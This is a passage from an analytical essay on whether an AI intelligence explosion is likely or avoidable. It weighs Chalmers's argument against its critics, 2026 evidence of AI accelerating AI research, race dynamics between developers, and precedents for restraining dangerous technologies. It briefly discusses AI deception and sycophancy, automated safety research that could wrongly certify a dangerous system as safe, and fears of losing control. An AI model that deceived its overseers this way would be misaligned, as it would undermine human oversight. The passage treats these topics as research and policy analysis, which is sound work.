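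Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as doing science. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode while scientific ability barely improves.

### What "absent defeaters" changes

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People may not want to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or the machines themselves may decline to build successors.

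The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. In an account that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which makes the conclusion trivial, since anything will happen if nothing prevents it. Chalmers rules out this reading in his paper. If machines are unable to design better machines, the argument is wrong, and their inability does not count as a defeater.

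The clause fills the gap between Good's "could" and his "would", and it turns a prophecy into a hypothesis. Singularitarians usually allow that only a catastrophe could prevent an explosion, but Chalmers allows that decisions could too. A person can accept all three of his premises and still expect no explosion, because governments might ban AI+. Someone who is 80% sure that an explosion would follow if nothing intervened, and who sees a 40% chance of a defeater, should put the probability of an explosion at 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

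A hypothesis must also be open to evidence against it. If engineers built AI+ and worked alongside it for fifty years, in peace and with plenty of money, but made hardly any further progress, the amplification premise would be false. But Chalmers counts limited resources as a defeater, and he admits that it is hard to distinguish a blocked ability from one that never existed. Someone could therefore blame any disappointing result on a shortage of chips. The test is fair only if both sides agree beforehand how many chips are enough.

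Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters. He does say an explosion might be inevitable if the first AI+ strongly wanted to create greater AI+ and no other AI+ existed to restrain it, though people would first have to build that machine.

### How fast must each doubling come?

The amplification premise is that improvements will follow one another, but it doesn't specify how quickly. Suppose the first doubling of machines' ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 24 however many doublings there are. If every doubling takes 12 months, growth is exponential. If each takes 20% longer than the last, growth is slower than exponential.

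| Each doubling takes | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | just under 24 months | just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 10% less time than the last | 6.5 years | 8.8 years | 10 years |
| The same time | 10 years | 20 years | no end date |
| 20% more time than the last | 26 years | 187 years | no end date |

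A runaway in the strict sense occurs only if the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. They do if each is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, however small. In the bottom row, ability after *t* months is (1 + *t*/60)^3.8 times its starting level. It keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The oldest version of the idea is the halving series, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. As in Worley's *FAQ*, machines move onto the faster chips they have designed and so finish the next design sooner. In Yudkowsky's version the first doubling takes two years, so the whole series takes four. Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the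 other.

In the 24-month series, the twentieth doubling would take about one minute. Nobody could design, manufacture and install a new chip in a minute, so by then all the progress would have to come from software. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series at some point, and argues only that machine intelligence could go far beyond human ability first.

It is hard to tell from the first few doublings whether a runaway or a slowdown is under way. If the first doubling takes a year, two doublings take about 23 months when each is 10% shorter than the last, and about 26 months when each is 20% longer, so researchers whose measurements were off by a few months could not tell which was happening.

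### Do the easy gains go first?

Hanson made the classic objection in 1998, in a published discussion of Vinge's essay. He imagined an engineer trying to make itself 1% smarter. If each further 1% is equally hard, each success shortens the next attempt, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder. Schools likewise teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but more and more slowly. Computers had been making engineers effectively much smarter for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the design problems had grown harder too.

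This objection is correct, but harder problems don't always prevent a runaway. The outcome depends on whether problems get harder faster than the designers improve. Designers who are twice as able can do a given job in half the time, so if the next doubling of ability is *k* times as hard as the last, it takes *k*/2 times as long. At *k* = 1, the doubling time halves. At *k* = 1.8, each doubling is much harder than the last but still takes 10% less time. At *k* = 2, the doubling time stays constant, so growth is exponential. At *k* = 2.4, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

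Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips show researchers becoming 18 times less productive over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. If each doubling also doubled the useful research machines could do, the next would take 1.14/2, or 57%, as long as the last, and progress would run away. If each doubling added only 10% to useful research, the next would take 1.14/1.10, or about 4%, longer. The rising difficulty of chip research is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. The remaining dispute is over how much better machines get at research when they have more computing power.

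Human minds also do most of the thinking in all of Hanson's examples. An engineer who gets a better computer still has the same brain. Hanson's evidence would be stronger if it came from designers who could copy themselves or run faster, but none existed in 1998.

Machines could keep improving forever and still not improve much. Chalmers describes machines whose gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never gets past about 1.21, so even infinitely many generations would leave the machines only about 21% better than at the start. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this point in response to Chalmers's paper. Chalmers replied that his argument specifies a minimum gain in every generation, so gains that shrink toward zero contradict a premise rather than expose an error in the logic. But he had no proof of that premise, and he conceded that the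 prospects for a full Singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was a little disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) gave six reasons to doubt a runaway, although he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He defined a Singularity as exponential growth in machine intelligence that quickly takes it orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. His position shows that someone can accept Chalmers's equivalence and extension premises while rejecting amplification.

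He first argued that faster chips alone don't make a machine more intelligent. As Vinge himself had pointed out, a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good argument against anyone who relies on hardware alone, but it has less force once machines reach human level, because a human-level researcher could achieve much more by thinking faster. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project. Such a being might be no cleverer than a physicist at any single step.

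Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they thought, and Walsh expected AI to repeat the lesson. He added that saying humans are clever enough to start an explosion assumes what is in dispute. The second complaint is fair, but Good's argument works even if humans aren't special, because it requires machines to become good enough to do the work of improving machines, which people mostly do at present.

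Walsh's third argument, which he considered among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns. People find it much easier to get better at chess than to get better at learning. Machine learning had recently transformed speech recognition, but the systems that recognised speech better did not improve the learning algorithm, which people had improved by hand. Walsh was right about the systems of 2016, but AI systems now devise and test training methods, which has weakened this argument more than his others.

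His argument from diminishing returns uses another series. If a machine first improves by half its original ability, and each later gain is half the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, so the machine never more than doubles its original ability. The ceiling depends on the first gain, but there is always one when gains shrink this quickly. If they shrink more slowly, there may be no ceiling. Gains of 10%, then 10/2%, then 10/3%, and so on eventually exceed any level, although machines would need more than 600 generations to double their ability.

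The last two arguments concern limits. Intelligence may have a ceiling, and Walsh saw little reason to assume it lies far above the human level, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the maximum. Walsh also pointed out that faster computers help little with some problems. If the time to solve a problem doubles with each item added to it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But Walsh acknowledged that people face the same difficulty and manage with approximate methods. So a machine could be far better than people at designing AI even if it could not solve the hardest cases exactly.

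### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most developed sceptical case. Thorstad, a philosopher, grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. Intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In the model he takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive examples are not enough.

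He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, United States regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on drug research. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one, even after adjusting for inflation. He argues that the problems themselves are hard, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty. But machines could still improve faster than the problems get harder, and the fall in drugs approved per dollar does not rule that out.

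The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research includes running experiments on scarce chips, and hardware research also involves mining, building factories and supplying energy. Commenters on Riley Harris's summary of the paper replied that researchers can work around a shortage, for instance by using more computing power to make up for a lack of data. One asked why bottlenecks had not stopped machines from becoming superhuman at chess. These replies show that some bottlenecks can be overcome, but an explosion requires overcoming all of them in turn. Still, research at ten times its old speed would make a decade of progress in a year, even if it never accelerated further.

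For his most distinctive evidence, Thorstad compares computing power with performance. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need far faster growth in computing than anyone has achieved.

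This finding depends partly on the measure. In chess, each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line means the odds grow exponentially. Walsh made the general point that exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad can fairly reply that people who predict an explosion must say what will explode and why it matters. The best measure is probably the time machines need to produce the next improvement, because that is the quantity in the doubling series.

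He also shows that Chalmers's comparison with Turing proves little. It draws on one moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, while the amplification premise is about what happens many generations later. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater design ability.

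Another commenter on Harris's summary cited growth models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. The models assume that AI can replace workers at most useful tasks and that the extra output can pay for more AI workers, who then produce more. They show that a runaway is compatible with diminishing returns, but not that the two assumptions are true. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. Thorstad offers them as one of five reasons for doubt and asks for arguments strong enough to overcome all five.

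Thorstad shows that a runaway is not certain and that Good's argument does not prove there will be one. His case supports a low probability only while good evidence of self-improvement is missing, and some evidence has appeared since he wrote.

### AI research by AI in 2026

The best measurement of a speed-up comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times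 as fast, which would fit a year of progress into about seven months.

This is strong evidence that AI now helps to improve AI, but it is not yet evidence of a runaway. If the speed-up stayed at 1.7, a doubling that once took 12 months would take seven, and so would the next one. Growth would be faster but still exponential. Hanson argued in 1998 that a one-time gain in speed brings a one-time jump in output and no lasting acceleration. A runaway requires the speed-up itself to keep rising. METR's estimate, much like Chalmers's example of Turing, is a single data point, so it cannot show whether that is happening. Several estimates made in the same way, with the number of staff and chips held constant, would be far more informative.

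Other results show that machines can already do some parts of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten common failures of AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models, and tried again. They found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

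In an earlier experiment that Anthropic describes, nine agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on the correct answers. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that price, a company could run many more agents than it could hire researchers. Walsh's claim that people have to improve learning methods by hand is no longer true.

But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when a score shows which one worked, but much of research is deciding what is worth trying before any score exists. The results don't show whether agents can do that part.

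Chalmers's warning that abilities may be only weakly linked applies here. If models get better at programming and raising benchmark scores faster than they gain research judgement, judgement could become the slow step that limits the whole process. Trial and error may partly replace judgement in research on making AI more capable, where plentiful benchmarks make ideas easy to test. It is a poorer substitute in safety research, where a failure may not show up until the system is in use.

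*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) develops this last worry. Even if no AI were secretly pursuing a goal of its own, automated research could produce a safety assessment that convinces people a dangerous system is safe. People who would have stopped after an accurate warning might then carry on, so a defeater that depended on their judgement would fail to prevent an explosion.

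### The forecasts

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, updated their forecast of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

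The group's forecasts have moved considerably within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update barely changed the dates, but the November update changed them sharply because METR's estimate put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. It is odd that general progress is behind schedule while the speed-up supposed to drive it is ahead. Either the benefits have not yet appeared in the measurements, or METR's central estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they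 doubted any would change the main conclusion.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also assume, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the speed-up AI gives to programmers will keep growing. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double, so a speed-up of 2 is followed by 3, then 5, then 9. This is a reasonable way to extend a trend, but if AI takes over the easy tasks first, the later doublings will take longer than the early ones.

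Patel also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that AI has advanced very quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, and that much of AI research can be checked this way too. A reader objected that AI was having no such effect in his own job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that current models do lack basic learning abilities, and that anyone who thinks they can already automate all office work is "totally wrong". His forecast requires AI to automate AI research first and other work later.

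Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the growth models, expects a slower change. In a discussion Patel hosted on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he and other founders of Mechanize wrote that the future of AI is already largely fixed. Believing that the outcome is inevitable is therefore separate from believing that it will come soon. The technologist Ramez Naam also argued, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that an explosion is not imminent.

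The advances of 2026 strongly support the claims that machines can do difficult intellectual work, that developers can keep extending the methods behind them, and that machines can speed up AI research. They lend some support to the claim that the speed-up will grow, since AI contributes far more to research than it did when Walsh wrote. But nobody has observed a series of AI generations in which each improves the next without the improvements getting smaller. The proportionality thesis is therefore still a forecast, as are the dates that depend on it.

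Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In Chalmers's terms, they assume no motivational defeater. So even people who expect an intelligence explosion to begin next year accept that a decision could delay it.

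## Does competition make the outcome unstoppable?

Vinge argued in 1993 that forbidding a technology only hands it to someone else. Even people who want to slow AI down take this argument seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks developers to improve their models more slowly, but he also warns that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

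A ban leaves a technology to others only if they can build it, want to, and are not bound by the ban. One country's law does not bind other countries, but an agreement among all capable developers would cover everyone able to build the technology. The premise is therefore a prediction that rivals cannot make such an agreement, or that one of them will break it.

### Do machines make history?

The economist Robert Heilbroner asked this in a 1967 essay, *Do Machines Make History?* He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner divided the idea into two claims, that technology develops in a fixed order and that each stage imposes a certain kind of society. He cited simultaneous inventions and the rarity of leaps far beyond existing knowledge as evidence for the first. For the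 second, he pointed out that a steam-mill, unlike a hand-mill, needs a factory, supervisors and a disciplined workforce.

Heilbroner accepted a moderate form of both claims, but he thought determinism described a particular period. Markets had freed technical change, while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this view, technology drives history when the institutions that guide it are weak, and people could build stronger ones.

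In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber complained that writers were using "technological determinism" for three different ideas:

- Normative: technology dominates because people judge everything by efficiency and have stopped asking whether it is right.
- Unintended consequences: technology has effects that nobody foresaw, so nobody controls the result.
- Nomological, or law-based: the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.

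Bimber thought only the law-based idea deserved to be called technological determinism, and it is the only one that would make a Singularity inevitable. The others would not, because people can change their standards and an unforeseen effect may still be avoidable. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever combined different kinds of reason in their case against trying to stop superintelligence. They called it "inherently part of the technological path we are on", which is a law-based claim, but they also cited its huge benefits, falling costs and the growing number of developers. Those three factors depend partly on what governments tax, fund and permit.

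Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, explained in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) how competition could determine technology's path even if everyone chooses freely. Societies adopt technologies for all sorts of reasons, including religion and taste. Societies whose technologies make them richer or stronger in war grow, conquer their neighbours or find imitators, while those that chose differently shrink or change their minds. Over time, the technologies that remain are the ones that help their owners compete, whether or not most people wanted them. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism.

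Japan's rulers, for example, had a real choice about guns for as long as competition was weak. In the seventeenth century they restricted the making of firearms, and Japanese gunsmiths largely stopped improving them. The country was at peace and almost closed to foreigners, so this did it little harm for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

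Dafoe's mechanism is therefore determinism with conditions. To apply it to superhuman AI, one has to assume at least four things:

1. Competition is so fierce that anyone who refuses the technology loses power or has to adopt it later.
2. The technology benefits its owner, even after subtracting the harm it does to the owner.
3. The competitors have no common authority and no agreement that they can enforce.
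4. Selection has enough time to work. Dafoe himself stresses scale, because determinism describes centuries and whole civilisations better than it describes single inventions.

The second condition is doubtful for a machine that its makers may be unable to control. The fourth is also a problem, because selection explains which technologies survive after many rounds, but a Singularity might require only one developer to build one machine. Whether that happens depends more on what each developer expects the others to do in the next few years than on who survives in the long run.

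### A race between two developers

Game theory can show when those expectations matter. Suppose two developers each decide whether to race towards superhuman AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and relative sizes affect the argument.

| This developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
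|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when a lone racer wins a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when a lone racer shares the risk | 2 | 1 |

If a lone racer wins a prize worth 4, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. A developer who races gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

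A lone racer might instead get only 2, because an uncontrolled machine would endanger its maker as well as everyone else. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, holding back yields 3(1 − *q*) on average and racing yields 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is below one half. At *q* = 0.4 it yields 1.8, against 1.6 for racing, and at *q* = 0.6 it yields 1.2, against 1.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

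American politicians disagree about which of these games they are in. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which implies that the race has a prize. Senator Bernie Sanders replied in effect that there may be no prize, since the industry's own leaders "acknowledge they are losing control". Which game it is depends on how well a developer could control superintelligence. Better safety methods could therefore backfire if they convinced a company that it could safely build superintelligence alone. That might raise the lone racer's payoff from 2 to 4 and turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

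Even the prisoner's dilemma does not make racing inevitable, because people can change the payoffs. In the version with a prize, whatever the rival does, racing is worth 1 more than holding back. An expected penalty above 1 reverses the choice. If a treaty set a penalty of 2 for racing, inspectors would have to catch only slightly more than half of those who raced.

Developers may also face each other repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another, and that each developer holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. If both hold back, each earns 3 a round for an average of two rounds, or 6 in total. A developer that races first earns 4 once and then 1 a round for an average of one more round, or 5 in total. With these numbers, restraint can survive if the chance of another round is at least one third. But if the first superhuman machine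 would quickly design far better ones, the winner might never face another round, and the threat of retaliation would not deter anyone. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger if an intelligence explosion is likely.

Having more rivals makes restraint harder. Suppose five rivals decide independently whether to race, and a single racer is enough to spoil the benefits of holding back. To keep the chance that at least one races below 50%, each rival's chance of racing must be below about 13%. Real developers do not decide independently, since they watch one another, hire one another's staff and answer to some of the same governments. Either an agreement or panic can spread through these ties.

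### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

In the stag hunt, two developers will both race if each thinks the other almost certainly will, and both will hold back if they trust each other. The technology and payoffs are the same in both cases, so only their beliefs make the difference. Someone who persuades both developers that superhuman AI is inevitable raises *q*, and can cause the race that seems to confirm the prediction. But if a lone racer wins a prize, racing is better at every value of *q*, so the developers' beliefs about each other don't affect the choice.

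This is why claims like the Mechanize founders' that AI's future is "already written" may influence the outcome as well as describe it. Fisher and Severini likewise observe that believing in AI's transformative power creates pressure to develop it first.

The atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, most of which the physicist Leo Szilard had written. It warned President Roosevelt that uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The warning helped lead to the Manhattan Project, whose purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb. But Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and Einstein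 came to regret signing the letter.

Roosevelt could not have known this in 1939, and preparing for a German bomb was reasonable. It is more troubling that the project continued after some of its scientists realized, by the end of 1944, that Germany had no bomb to compete with. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but hardly anyone followed. The case shows that a race can start without a real competitor and continue after people find that out. It does not show that there would have been no bomb without the letter, because physicists in several countries understood the principle.

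Moore's law is a less frightening example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. A new generation of chips requires lenses, chemicals, measuring tools and design software from many different companies, and none of them wants to finish years before or after the others. From the early 1990s the American chip industry therefore published a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It listed what each kind of supplier would have to achieve by which year for the trend to continue, and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

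Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it left the curve. Part of the curve's regularity came from engineers using it as a schedule, though Kurzweil treats it as evidence of a law of progress. Belief alone did not sustain the trend. It began decades before the roadmap existed, and it slowed in the 2010s because shrinking transistors had become so difficult and expensive, even though everyone in the industry still wanted it to continue.

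The roadmap proves that fierce competitors can coordinate on a pace of progress, but not that they could coordinate on a slower one. Companies that got ahead of the roadmap won customers, and in the late 1990s their efforts to beat it shortened the gap between chip generations from about three years to two. Companies would likewise gain by exceeding a limit on AI, so the limit would need inspections or penalties that a roadmap could do without.

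### Technologies that people have held back

If competition always won, no group of rivals would ever have given up a useful technology. Several have, with mixed success.

The most complete success is the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, which companies sold for use in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists identified the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

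The protocol changed countries' incentives. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating still occurred. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

This case is relevant to AI because competing companies gave up a profitable product worldwide. But the chemical makers could sell substitutes, and consumers did not care which gas their refrigerators used. The nearest substitute for superhuman AI would be powerful systems that each work in one field, such as medicine, and a government seeking military dominance might not accept them instead. The banned gases also mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, whereas a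 training run inside a data centre leaves no such trace.

Human reproductive cloning has been held back for nearly thirty years without a binding worldwide treaty. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. The Council of Europe adopted a ban on cloning people in 1998, many countries passed their own, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, so the remaining technical barrier is probably not very high, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person.

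The resemblance to AI is weak, because a cloned baby gives a country or company almost no advantage. Dafoe's mechanism would lead us to expect restraint there. A norm is also poor protection if one laboratory can break it and a single breach would be irreversible. In a related case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, though most of his colleagues considered such editing unacceptable. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the twins had already been born.

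Biological weapons are the clearest case of failed restraint. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

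The convention has never had inspectors. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leading scientists, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind after touring the abandoned American sites in December 1991. Such mistrust makes hunters desert in a stag hunt, although it was probably not the only Soviet motive.

This is a warning for AI because both technologies are hard to separate from legitimate work. The same equipment can grow anthrax or make vaccines, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or a permitted one. Large AI projects may be easier to find, since they need a lot of electricity and scarce chips, while a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. But inspectors would also have to work out what the chips were computing.

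Nuclear weapons test the premise most severely, because they give such a large military advantage. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and by 2025 nine countries had nuclear weapons. Sweden worked towards a bomb but gave up the effort. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built weapons, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

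These decisions are strong evidence against the claim that no state can refuse an overwhelming advantage. But many of the countries that refrained had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which partly substituted for having their own weapons. Inspectors could also concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make. For AI, they might focus on advanced chips, which only a few factories can produce, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. The cost of building a given model also falls over time. If it halved every year, a $1 billion project would cost about $1 million after ten years. OpenAI expects today's leading capabilities to become broadly available, including through models that anyone can download.

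A more serious difference is timing. The treaty slowed the spread of a weapon that several countries already had, and nothing stopped the United States from building the first one. A Singularity might follow from the first superhuman machine, so an agreement that only limited later ones could come too late.

None of these treaties is much more than half a century old, so they cannot show that people could hold back a technology forever. They also do not show that a ban on superhuman AI would last even ten years. But they do disprove the claim that when some forbid a technology, others will always develop it. Anyone who still calls the Singularity inevitable needs to explain why restraint must fail for AI in particular when it has succeeded for other technologies. The potential rewards of AI and the difficulty of inspection are good reasons to think restraint will be hard, but they do not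 prove that it will fail.

### The proposals of 2026

AI companies began to discuss restraint seriously in 2026, after their own systems had frightened them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety. Soon afterwards, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September Altman told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that consensus could be difficult to reach.

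These pauses count against the simplest version of the premise, in which no company ever gives up an advantage, but they were short and partial, and commercial pressure continued. On 29 September, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) more accurately calls it voluntary. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

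Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that on 23 November Pachocki made a more specific proposal, for the industry to share limits based on a measure called perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is on average. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

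A week later Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their call for limits on how far AI may exceed people. In Constantin's account, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for that threshold, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated.

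Those omissions matter a great deal in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise without a penalty leaves racing as the better choice. In a stag hunt, even a promise can help if it makes each company more confident that the others will cooperate. Publishing the measurements may also help, because companies that can see one another's progress are less likely to race because they wrongly believe a rival is ahead, though publication may also reveal that a rival really is ahead.

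Perplexity has an obvious weakness as a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which taught models to reason through problems. A limit that barred models with much better perplexity than GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. He still thinks the measure is useful and praises OpenAI for revealing it.

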